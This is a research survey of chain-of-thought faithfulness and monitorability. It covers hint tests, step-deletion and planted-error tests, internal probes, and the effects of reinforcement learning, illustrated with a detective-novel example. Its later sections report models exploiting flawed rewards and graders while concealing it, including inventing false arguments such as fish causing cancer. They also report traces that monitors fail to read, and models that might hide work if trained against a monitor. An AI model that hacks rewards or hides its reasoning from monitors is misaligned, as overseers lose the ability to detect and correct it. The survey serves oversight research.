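Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a hint would appear if the model had more chances to mention it. They generated 128 outputs per question and kept those in which the answer moved to the hinted option. If c of n such outputs verbalise the hint, the chance that a random selection of k outputs includes at least one of them is

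$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint, this figure approached 90% at k = 16 for Google's Gemma 3 but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. The figure hardly rose when the hints were in metadata or in a visual pattern.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. If only 4 of 40 outputs verbalise the hint, the formula gives 10% for one output and about 88% for sixteen. Any model that occasionally verbalises a hint will score well with enough attempts. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the flat results for the other hints are evidence against such luck, but results would also be flat for a hint that a model almost never verbalises. An acknowledgement in one trace also doesn't help someone who reads only a different trace.

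Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question and c the trace the model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with the hint and c_h the trace it then writes, which does not verbalise the hint. If the hint points to D, the two effects, averaged over questions, are

$$\text{direct}=P(D\mid x_h,c)-P(D\mid x,c)\qquad \text{indirect}=P(D\mid x,c_h)-P(D\mid x,c)$$

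The direct effect is the change in the probability of D when the hint is added but the original trace is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the new trace replaces the original and the hint is left out of the prompt. If the probability of D is 10% with neither, 30% with only the hint, and 45% with only the new trace, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35.

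With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions. These traces did not contain the hint, but they passed on part of its influence. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata hints and smaller for visual-pattern hints. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, however, the new traces made the hinted answer less likely with metadata hints.

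These results show that at least some such traces contribute to the decision, but a trace can do so without revealing why the model reached its conclusion. If a user mentions suspecting the gardener, the remark may lead the model to collect only the evidence against the gardener, and that one-sided list may then produce the verdict. The list would be part of the computation, but the reader would not learn why it omits Marta's burnt envelope.

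The language model that judged verbalisation in this study was also unreliable. Only 36% of the traces it marked as verbalising the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the traces that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* uses a stricter test that also counts cases in which the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue. These cases made up 67 to 76% of the total, and many models failed to mention the cue in them. This omission matters to someone who wants a full list of what the model considered, but it is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a cue that had no effect does not help explain the answer.

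### Reasoning that the model has to write down

Copying an answer from a hint takes almost no computation. If a model needs written steps to use a piece of information, that information is much more likely to appear in the trace. Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving Gemini models either simple hints or encoded ones. The models often followed the simple hints without mentioning them. They followed the encoded hints barely more often than chance would predict, and when they did, they worked through the decoding in the trace.

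In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) repeated the experiment with 11 models from six families. One of their complex hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4. The model has to work out that X is 23 and D is 3, add them to get 26, and divide by 4. The remainder is 2, so the answer is option C.

With simple hints, the share of answers that silently followed the hint was above the no-hint baseline by 3 percentage points (gpt-oss-120b) to 38 points (GPT-5.5). With complex hints, it was at most 5 points above the baseline. Dhoot and Hao point out that a model may ignore a complex hint because it can't decode it or because it is less inclined to follow it, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

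*Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a similar result. When a model needed its trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. This result concerns monitorability, and it can hold even if the trace leaves out much of the computation.

*Necessity Protects Chain of Thought Monitoring by Prevention*, a small course project from 2026, draws a narrower conclusion. Its prompts to three small models contained remarks such as "I already worked this out and got 342". These remarks changed at most 2.2% of answers to school mathematics problems, but up to 41% of answers to questions that mainly required recall. When its recall answers changed, one model, Gemma 3, acknowledged the remark in only 1 of 489 cases. Needing to reason seemed to protect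 the models from the remarks, but too few mathematics answers changed to show whether the models would have reported the influence. A model can also check a suggested number by doing the calculation, which may explain the protection equally well.

Whether a task requires a trace also depends on the model. Dhoot and Hao found that most of their models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models become able to do more without writing, the protection covers fewer tasks. So far, models often show their work even when they don't have to. On hints that needed decoding, including those a model could decode without a trace, no model concealed its use of the hint in more than 30% of cases. Dhoot and Hao warn that models could stop showing this work if developers trained them against a monitor.

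The argument applies only weakly to plot-hole detection and character description, because models did at least as well on these tasks with little or no trace. A hint could influence the answer on either task without affecting any written step.

### What a hint test on a novel would need

All the hint tests described here used short questions, and there appears to be no published test on a whole novel. Researchers could build one around the missing letter by rewriting the story so that the evidence against Marta is about as strong as the evidence against the gardener. If the evidence clearly pointed to one of them, a hint would rarely change the model's answer, and there would be few cases to study.

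Researchers would give the model the whole book and ask who took the letter, 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a remark that the user suspects the gardener. The runs without the remark would measure how often the model names the gardener anyway. This is better than assuming that random changes of answer are spread evenly across the characters, because some characters are more natural suspects than others. Suppose the model names the gardener in 25 runs without the remark and in 60 with it. The remark then accounts for about 35 of the 60. If 14 of those 60 traces mention the remark, the raw score is 14 / 60, or 23%, and the corrected score is 14 / 35, or 40%.

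The hint must come from outside the story, such as a user's remark, a file name or a stray note from an editor. If researchers instead added a scene in which the gardener hides an envelope, that scene would be evidence. It ought to influence the model, and citing it would be ordinary grounded reasoning.

The position of the hint also matters. The course project placed its remark just before the instruction to answer, because a model can lose track of a cue that comes before a long question. If more than 100,000 tokens of a novel separate the remark from the instruction, a model might ignore the remark because it failed to retrieve it. Researchers could place the remark before the book in some runs and after it in others, and ask the model in separate runs what the user had suggested.

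They could also look for influence that no trace mentions, as Cornish and Rogers did when they counted how often R1 rechecked its answers. If traces mention Marta's burnt envelope in 80 runs without the remark and in 30 with it, the remark has changed which evidence the model selects, which a reader could not tell from any single trace.

Character descriptions and chapter plans have no fixed set of answers, so researchers could test a hint by adding a remark that Marta is manipulative and comparing how many descriptions call her that with and without the remark. Reversed questions, which need no hint, would also work on a novel. If a model argues in one conversation that Marta had a better opportunity than the gardener, and in another that the gardener had a better opportunity than Marta, at least one of its arguments must be wrong.

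With famous novels, the strongest hint may be what the model already learned about the book in training. The model may repeat a study guide's judgment of a character and then cite scenes that support it. Researchers can't remove that knowledge by editing the prompt, but they could change the names and one decisive event in the book, then check whether the model's judgment fits the altered text or the original.

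## Removing and altering steps: does the answer depend on the trace?

In altered-step tests, researchers change part of the trace and check whether the answer changes too. They are looking for steps that had no influence on the answer, whereas hint tests are meant to find influences that are missing from the trace.

### Four ways to alter a trace

In another version of the missing-letter story, a model names Marta as the thief after writing three steps:

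1. Only Marta, the gardener and the cook had keys to the study.
2. The gardener was in hospital that week.
3. The cook was away at her son's wedding.

Researchers can alter such a trace in four main ways:

- Cut it short. They keep only step 1 and make the model answer at once. If it still names Marta, it did not need steps 2 and 3.
- Insert an error. They change step 2 to put Marta in hospital, remove step 3 and let the model continue. A model that relies on the step should go on to suspect someone else.
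- Delete a step. Without step 2, the trace no longer rules out the gardener.
- Show one step alone. Step 2 by itself does not point to Marta.

Most later work builds on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which studied a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant whose traces for multiple-choice questions averaged four sentences. The researchers cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and recorded how often the answer matched the one given with the full trace. In a second test, they had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then had the assistant continue from there.

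In one example, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows four of the eight tasks. A score of 0 means the alteration never changed the answer, and higher scores mean it changed the answer more often.

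| Task | Cutting short | Inserting an error | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model hardly used its trace for school science but relied on it heavily for algebra. On the logic questions, the trace often determined the answer but barely improved accuracy, and on text completion it lowered accuracy. A trace can therefore influence a model's answers without making them more accurate. So although Qwen3-8B's character descriptions often got worse when it reasoned first, this does not mean that it ignored its trace.

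Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models usually depended less on their traces than smaller ones did. They caution that dependence and faithfulness are different. For example, a model may settle on an answer early and then accurately describe how it got there.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, turned deletion and single-step tests into two numbers. For a trace of n steps,

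$$\mathrm{necessity}=\frac{\text{steps whose removal changes the answer}}{n}\qquad \mathrm{sufficiency}=\frac{\text{steps that alone give the answer}}{n}$$

They combine these into a score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency), which is meant to be high when the model really works through its steps.

Suppose a model has to name the thief from a trace, without the novel, and the full trace leads it to answer Marta. If researchers delete the step about the keys, it might name the butler instead. Deleting the step about the hospital might change the answer to the gardener, and deleting the one about the wedding might change it to the cook. Necessity is then 3/3, because each deletion changes the answer. Sufficiency is 0/3, because no single step is enough to identify Marta.

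The result is different for the original version of the story, where the three steps are that Marta had a key, burned an envelope and confessed. Each step points to her by itself, so if researchers delete any one, the other two still point to her.

| Steps in the trace | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys, hospital, wedding | 3/3 | 0/3 | 1 |
| Key, envelope, confession | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0 |

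A model could make full use of all the steps in both cases, so a low score may only reflect redundant clues.

Basu and Chakraborty answer this objection by arguing that redundancy can't explain very low scores, since a necessity of 0.1% would require a thousand independent routes to the answer. But two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because after any single deletion the other route still leads to the same answer.

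### Sixteen models and one puzzling result

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six tasks. The table gives necessity and sufficiency for some of these models on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
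| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| Grok-4 with reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Most general-purpose models had a necessity below 18% on both tasks, with MiniMax-M2.5 as the main exception. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity between 74% and 88% on five of the six tasks and 24% on medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that models learn to use their steps through reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that producing a trace is not enough.

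The low figures could easily have another cause, because the prompt in both tests repeats the original question along with the remaining steps. GPT-5.4 can judge a film review by reading it, so it will usually give the same verdict whichever sentence of its analysis the researchers remove or keep.

The figures for o4-mini are harder to believe. A review is either positive or negative, so guessing would recover the original verdict about half the time, but o4-mini recovered it from a single step only 1.6% of the time, even with the review in the prompt. Shuffling the sentences of its reasoning changed the verdict 91% of the time. This could happen if the software often failed to find an answer in o4-mini's replies and counted those failures as changes. Such errors affected another part of the study, where fixing the answer-reading software lowered Claude Opus's necessity on topic classification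 from 73% to 3.5%.

The tested sentences also came from the models' visible responses. OpenAI hides o4-mini's reasoning trace, so even an accurate figure would describe only the explanation users see. The study is therefore weak evidence that o4-mini depends on its trace.

A smaller experiment in the same study is more useful for thinking about fiction because the models had to weigh conflicting evidence, as a reader must with an ambiguous character. Basu and Chakraborty wrote short reviews with either one clear signal or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Three models depended more on individual steps when the signals conflicted. Necessity rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 18% to 30% for gpt-oss-120b.

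### Planted errors and self-correction

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, report what looks like the opposite effect of reasoning training. They started from correct solutions, planted an error in one step, removed everything after it and let the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, correct it openly, or reach the right answer without comment. This table shows how often three models followed the error:

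| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on harder tasks. To test whether the kind of error explained this, Jia and Mu altered numbers in both easy and hard arithmetic. Gemma followed 3.9% of these errors on school problems and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic. Among exam subjects, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for facts about the world. The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because two human annotators checked a sample of supposed failures there and judged 40% to be correct answers that the software had misread.

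The distilled DeepSeek model, which was trained to imitate R1's outputs, followed errors much less than Llama on every task. This is the opposite of what one might expect if, as Basu and Chakraborty argue, training for reasoning makes a model depend more on its steps.

Both studies used GSM8K, so a difference in tasks does not explain the conflict. Deleting a step changed the 32-billion-parameter distilled model's answer 91% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter one followed only 5% of planted errors. The difference in size may explain some of the gap, but the tests also measure different things, because a model has to answer from the remaining steps after a deletion but can keep working and correct the mistake after a planted error.

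A model may also keep its answer after a planted error because it has corrected the error. If the planted step puts Marta in hospital and the model replies that the gardener was the patient, it must have read the step and compared it with the story. A test that counts only changed answers can't distinguish this from a model that never used the step, because the answer stays the same in both cases. A model could therefore depend heavily on sound steps and still reject false ones, which would make the two results compatible.

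It is unclear how often this happened. A language model judge found open corrections in 46% of the distilled model's continuations on exam questions and 11% on school maths. But whether the judge classed a continuation as correcting the error or passing over it depended heavily on the judge's instructions. For one large set of continuations that did not follow the error, changing the instructions moved the share classed as silent recoveries from 4% to 89%. Human annotators also classed many of the supposed corrections as silent.

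For the distilled model, Jia and Mu planted errors in the solution it writes after its thinking block, not in the block itself. If the block remained in the prompt, the model could have copied the right result from there.

### The line that states the answer

The result of a deletion test also depends on whether the trace states its conclusion. Suppose the trace about the keys, the hospital and the wedding has a fourth line, "So Marta took the letter." If researchers delete any one line, the rest still identify Marta, because the last line names her and the three clues together single her out. Necessity falls from 3/3 to 0/4, although the model may have reasoned in the same way. Basu and Chakraborty's procedure drops only sentences under 15 characters, so it would keep a conclusion like this one.

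Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured this effect by giving models written solutions to school maths problems. When the solution ended with a line stating the answer, corrupting its last third lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. When Garcia removed the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, which suggests that the model had relied mainly on the stated answer rather than on the calculations near the end.

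Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The model was right 40% of the time when the reasoning was sound but the answer line was wrong, and 95% of the time when the reasoning was corrupted but the answer line was correct. The answer line had much less effect in larger models, and Qwen 2.5 32B followed a wrong one in only about 1% of cases.

For future studies, Garcia recommends checking how well the model does from the question alone, which would have helped with the film reviews. Garcia also recommends recording where the trace states the answer and testing every position.

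### Answers settled before the trace ends

Altering a trace can put the model in an unusual situation. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, instead compared a model's internal activity with what it had written so far. They studied an updated DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions, and tried to predict the final answer at each point in the trace using three methods:

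- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, gave a probability for each option.
- A forced answer came from the model itself after the researchers cut the trace at that point.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could predict the model's answer. For a question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% probability to one option before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

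On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe of R1's internal signals instead started near chance and became more accurate at about the same rate as the monitor. The gap between the probe and the monitor also tended to be smaller in smaller models, which find the recall questions harder. A model may therefore write a long trace for an easy question after it has already settled on its answer, while its trace for a hard question is more likely to show it working the answer out.

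The method probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the monitor was instructed to abstain until the text indicated an answer. The rest of the trace was also not necessarily useless once the probe was confident, since later steps could still have overturned the answer. They rarely did. When R1 stopped as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens.

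R1 expressed doubt less often in traces where the probe was confident throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking appeared in 2.0% of steps in those traces, compared with 4.5% in ordinary traces. In a question about Python, R1 noticed a difference between versions of the language, and both its written answer and the probe's prediction changed at about that point. Across many traces, however, there was no consistent order, and the internal change came sometimes before the words and sometimes after. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but poor evidence that it changed its mind at that moment.

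In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, a small study of internal activity, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) also found a difference between easy and hard cases. They planted flawed steps in Qwen3-4B's reasoning as it judged whether requests for music playlists were safe. A flawed step changed the model's internal safety signal for many steps in hard cases but only briefly in easy ones. Some difference was to be expected, because they had defined hard cases as those in which such errors affected the outcome.

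### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

A reader who can't run these tests has to judge from the text which steps were important. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can do this. To measure a step's importance, they ran the model 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer:

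$$\text{importance of step }k=P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{trace up to and including }k)-P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{trace before }k)$$

They call this quantity the step's advantage. It applies to a single step, whereas GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an output.

One trace for a geometry problem contains two similar-looking steps, one raising the possibility that the model misread the problem and the other that it misplaced point A. The first step had no measurable effect, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

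In the traces of Qwen3-1.7B with thinking turned off, only 1.8% of steps were important, meaning that they changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Larger models that tried to identify these steps from the text did better than chance but far worse than the best performance possible given the noise in the measurements.

Du and colleagues then trained models for this job and looked at the 0.5% of steps that the models rated most important. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, 55 to 60% of these steps actually were important, about as many as the noise allowed. In traces that ended in a right answer, only 8 to 16% were, although around 72% was possible. Some of the important steps in the wrong-answer traces may have been easy to find, because the decisive step was often the one that stated the answer.

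The readers in this study were language models, but there is also some evidence about people. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, made models unlearn individual steps and checked whether their answers changed. People did not find the most influential steps especially plausible as explanations, so an editor who skims a trace for the step that determined the answer may well choose the wrong one.

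A step can also score zero on this measure of importance even when the conclusion depends on it. Suppose a model nearly always works out that the gardener was in hospital, whether or not that step is already in the trace. It names Marta in 48 of 50 runs started just before the step and in 48 of 50 started just after it. The step's importance is zero, because the model would have supplied the same fact anyway. But if researchers delete the step and demand an immediate answer, the model may name the gardener. Researchers can therefore use deletion to test whether a conclusion needs a step, and repeated runs to find where in the trace the outcome was still open.

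### When the trace and the source disagree

In narrative tasks, the long source text is still in the prompt when the model answers, so the model can draw on either the text or the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) studies which one a model follows. The researchers took questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and made a second version of the paragraphs with a different answer, for example by changing Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. The model wrote a trace from one version. The researchers then swapped in the other version, kept the trace, and asked for an answer.

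They gave the model the trace in two ways. In continuation, they placed the trace in the model's thinking block, after the paragraphs, and the model went directly to the answer. In a separate call, they turned thinking off and sent a new request with the question, the trace and then the paragraphs. The table shows the results for tests without distracting paragraphs. The gain is how much the trace improved accuracy when it agreed with the paragraphs.

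| Model and question set | Gain, continuation | Gain, separate call | Followed the source, continuation | Followed the source, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, HotpotQA | 5.2 points | 8.3 points | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 6.6 points | 3.7 points | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 13.7 points | 11.1 points | 11.8% | 62.1% |
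| Gemma 4 E4B, MuSiQue | 14.4 points | 19.0 points | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 14.1 points | 9.6 points | 10.7% | 40.7% |

When the models continued directly from the outdated trace, they mostly repeated it, even though the current paragraphs contradicted it. They followed the paragraphs much more often when they answered in a separate call. The trace improved accuracy by similar amounts in both arrangements, so only removing the trace would not have revealed this difference.

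For Gemma and Qwen, most of the difference came from the order of the material. The two models followed the source 27 to 37 percentage points less often when the separate call put the paragraphs before the trace. For gpt-oss-20b, the order mattered less than whether the trace was in the thinking block.

The models relied mainly on the trace's conclusion. For two Qwen models, the last line alone was almost as useful as the whole trace, which fits Garcia's results. Telling Qwen3-14B to check the trace against the paragraphs did not help, and the model followed the source in only 12.9% of conflicts. When it reasoned again from the current paragraphs, with the old trace included as notes that might be wrong, it followed the source in 86.6% of them.

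The source texts had at most 20 paragraphs, so the results may not carry over directly to novels. However, distracting paragraphs generally made the models less likely to follow the source, and a novel contains far more distracting text. For gpt-oss-20b in a separate call, they lowered the rate of following the source on MuSiQue from 62.1% to 41.3%.

The setup for character descriptions resembles continuation because it placed the supplied notes inside the thinking tags. If those notes named the wrong foster father for Demon Copperhead, the generator might well repeat the error even if the right name was also in its input. Likewise, if an author revises chapter 20 after a model has reasoned about the book, having the model reason again would be safer than asking it to check its old trace.

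### Running these tests on a chapter plan

All of these studies used questions with short answers, where researchers can see at once whether the answer has changed. A chapter plan will differ a little every time the model writes one. Most of the tests would still work with a graded measure instead:

| Test | How to run it on a plan | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Stop the trace early and insert "In summary:" | How well the new plans help predict the real chapter |
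| Insert an error | Change one event in the trace and let the planner continue | Share of new plans that contain the changed event |
| Delete a step | Remove every step about one event | Fall in the original plan's probability |
| Show one step alone | Keep one step and the story material | Share of the trace's effect that the step recovers |
| Run from before and after a step | Write 50 plans from each point | Change in the share of plans that contain an event |
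| Probe internal activity | Train a classifier on one yes-or-no detail, such as whether a character dies | How early it predicts the detail |
| Change the source | Edit a character sheet but keep the old trace | Share of plans that follow the new sheet |

Ye, Loffgren and Kotadia (2026) already used a graded measure in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They corrupted one reasoning step, removed the later ones and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer shrank, even if its answer stayed the same.

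For a plan, the natural equivalent is the probability of the original text. Let x be the story material, r the trace and a the plan of m tokens. Let r₋ₖ be the trace without step k, and r_k that step alone. Then

$$\mathrm{necessity}_k=\frac{1}{m}\big[\log P(a\mid x,r)-\log P(a\mid x,r_{-k})\big]$$

$$\mathrm{sufficiency}_k=\frac{\log P(a\mid x,r_k)-\log P(a\mid x)}{\log P(a\mid x,r)-\log P(a\mid x)}$$

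Suppose the plan's average log-probability per token is −1.50 with no trace, −1.20 with the whole trace, −1.25 without step k and −1.40 with only step k. The step's necessity is then 0.05 per token. Over a plan of 100 tokens this adds up to 5, so removing the step makes the plan e⁵ ≈ 148 times less probable. The step's sufficiency is 0.10 / 0.30, so the step alone provides a third of the trace's effect.

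These numbers can be misleading when the plan repeats phrases from the trace. A step that contains the words "the egg turns black" makes a plan with those words more probable, even if the planner would have included the event anyway. Researchers should therefore also have the planner write new plans, then count the events in them.

In the plan for *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, the girls hide their bundle in the doctor's office. Researchers could write this hiding place into the trace in one set of runs and change it to the doctor's car in another. If 40 of 50 plans use the office in the first set and 35 of 50 use the car in the second, the hiding place in the plan depends on the trace. The test needs a detail that the story material leaves open. If the synopsis gave the hiding place, the plan might take it from there and still depend on the trace for other details.

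## What reinforcement learning does to faithfulness, and attempts to improve it

Researchers usually run hint tests and altered-step tests on a finished model. A few groups have repeated such tests during reinforcement learning, or compared the same model before and after it, to find out whether training makes traces more or less faithful.

Reinforcement learning may or may not make traces more faithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that training in effect searches for the traces most useful for reaching a high-scoring answer, so a trace should contain reasoning that helps. But rewarding only the outcome does not train a model to mention a hint or avoid a shortcut.

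### Hints and flawed rewards

Chen and colleagues tracked an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during outcome-based training on hard mathematics and programming problems. According to Anthropic, they had noticed that models seldom used their unfaithful traces to reach an answer. They expected that training on harder problems would lead the model to rely on its trace and therefore mention hints more often.

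At first, the rate at which traces verbalised a hint rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. A relative rise of 63% would take a score of 10% only to 16.3%. The rates then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training. One possible reason is that the model trained on problems that required long reasoning, while the test questions were easy enough to answer without any.

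In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used a flawed reward, which the model earned by choosing wrong answers hinted at in the prompts. The model learned to choose these answers on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the training environments its traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In many traces, the model invented a case for the wrong answer, such as a long argument that eating fish increases the risk of cancer. In others, it reasoned towards the right answer, then abruptly switched to the wrong one.

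The experiment is an extreme case, since the shortcut took no computation and always earned the reward. But rewards for writing also have flaws. LongWriter-Zero learned to use stock openings because they scored well, and the experiment suggests that this reason would rarely appear in its traces.

Traces can also become less informative when the reward does not depend on them. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO on tasks with flawed graders. In one task, the grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem. In another, the model had to translate theorems into a formal language, and the grader checked only whether the result compiled. On both tasks, a monitor that read the traces became much worse at detecting when the model had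 exploited the flaw.

A language model then rated the final traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is how much of the reasoning behind the output a trace contains. On the theorem task, the traces scored 4.0 for legibility and 0.98 for coverage, so a trace can be easy to read and still omit most of that reasoning.

### Early gains that depend on the training data

Ordinary training sometimes improves traces as a side effect. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied when this happens. They used GRPO to train two small models that already wrote long traces, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They rewarded only correct answers and format. At intervals, another language model monitored the traces in a range of tests, most of which used planted hints.

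Their measure of monitorability multiplies the share of real influences that the monitor detects by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. If it detects 80% of the influences and clears 75% of the other cases, the score is 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.60. A monitor that reports an influence every time scores zero, because it never clears anything.

The table shows the changes in this score, averaged over both models and over tests in science, programming and general knowledge. Instruction-following data consists of requests with explicit constraints that software can check.

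| Training data | Largest gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and training on mathematics alone later reversed some of it. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two periods, because the early figure is the highest score in the first 300 steps. That peak may include some luck, and later scores are compared with it.

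The type of training data also mattered. When Qwen3-4B trained only on science questions, its monitorability fell slightly on science and more clearly on programming. Adding a final stage of instruction-following data to a model trained on everything else raised its peak score from 0.542 to 0.639, and the smaller model's from 0.420 to 0.566. Both peaks were also higher than those from training on all the data at once. However, the two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, so the order of the data may not explain the difference.

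This could be useful for fiction, because a request for a story often contains constraints on length, point of view and plot. But Xiong and colleagues did not test story writing.

Models' capability correlated only weakly with the monitorability of their traces, and in some areas the correlation was negative. Training on very hard problems produced almost no gain in monitorability, while problems of medium difficulty produced a larger one. This is evidence against the idea that hard problems alone will make traces faithful.

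Xiong and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gains. They found that higher monitorability was associated with more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, but not with a stronger causal effect of the trace on the answer. A model that attends more to its prompt may mention more of its contents, including the hint. That would make the trace easier to monitor, but it doesn't show that the model relies more on the trace to reach its answer.

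### Better judgements with less use of the trace

Tasks with images resemble narrative tasks because the source stays available while the model answers, so the answer can bypass the trace.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested five open vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The models had been trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions about such things as counting and the positions of objects. Suppressing the trace changed accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points in 23 of 25 comparisons and raised it by more than five points in the other two.

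The researchers also started some traces with a false statement about the image. Some models still chose the right answer even though their traces concluded in favour of the wrong one. The models least affected by the false statements had the most mismatches between trace and answer, even when their traces had not been altered. In the researchers' own training runs, accuracy improved but these mismatches became more common, particularly after many steps.

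Zhao and colleagues call a trace faithful if its conclusion matches the answer. This is weaker than faithfulness as defined here, because a trace can match the answer without having determined it, though a mismatch is good evidence that the trace did not determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues restored the agreement between trace and answer by adding a reward for it. When they combined this reward with training on misleading captions, however, training became unstable, and models risked falling back on shortcuts.

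Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, tested the role of the trace more directly, on a judgement task. A model is given a picture, writes a trace about its quality and gives a score, which the researchers compare with the average score from human viewers. They trained some models with GRPO to match the human scores and others to rank pictures in the same order as people did, and neither reward depended on the trace.

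The table shows the rank correlation between the models' scores and those of human viewers. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The image stayed the same in every condition, and only the trace changed. "Exchanged" means that trained models received the untrained model's trace for the same image, and untrained models received traces from the models trained on scores.

| Model | Own trace | Trace about another image | Filler | Exchanged |
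|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.651 | 0.876 |
| 7B, trained on scores | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.893 | 0.879 |
| 7B, trained on order | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.930 | 0.909 |
| 32B, untrained | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.593 | 0.792 |
| 32B, trained on scores | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.806 | 0.659 |

When given a trace about the wrong image, the untrained 7B model's scores were almost unrelated to the image it was shown. After training, the same change made little difference to the 7B models. The trained 32B model still followed the wrong trace to a large extent, so training does not always make a model less dependent on its trace.

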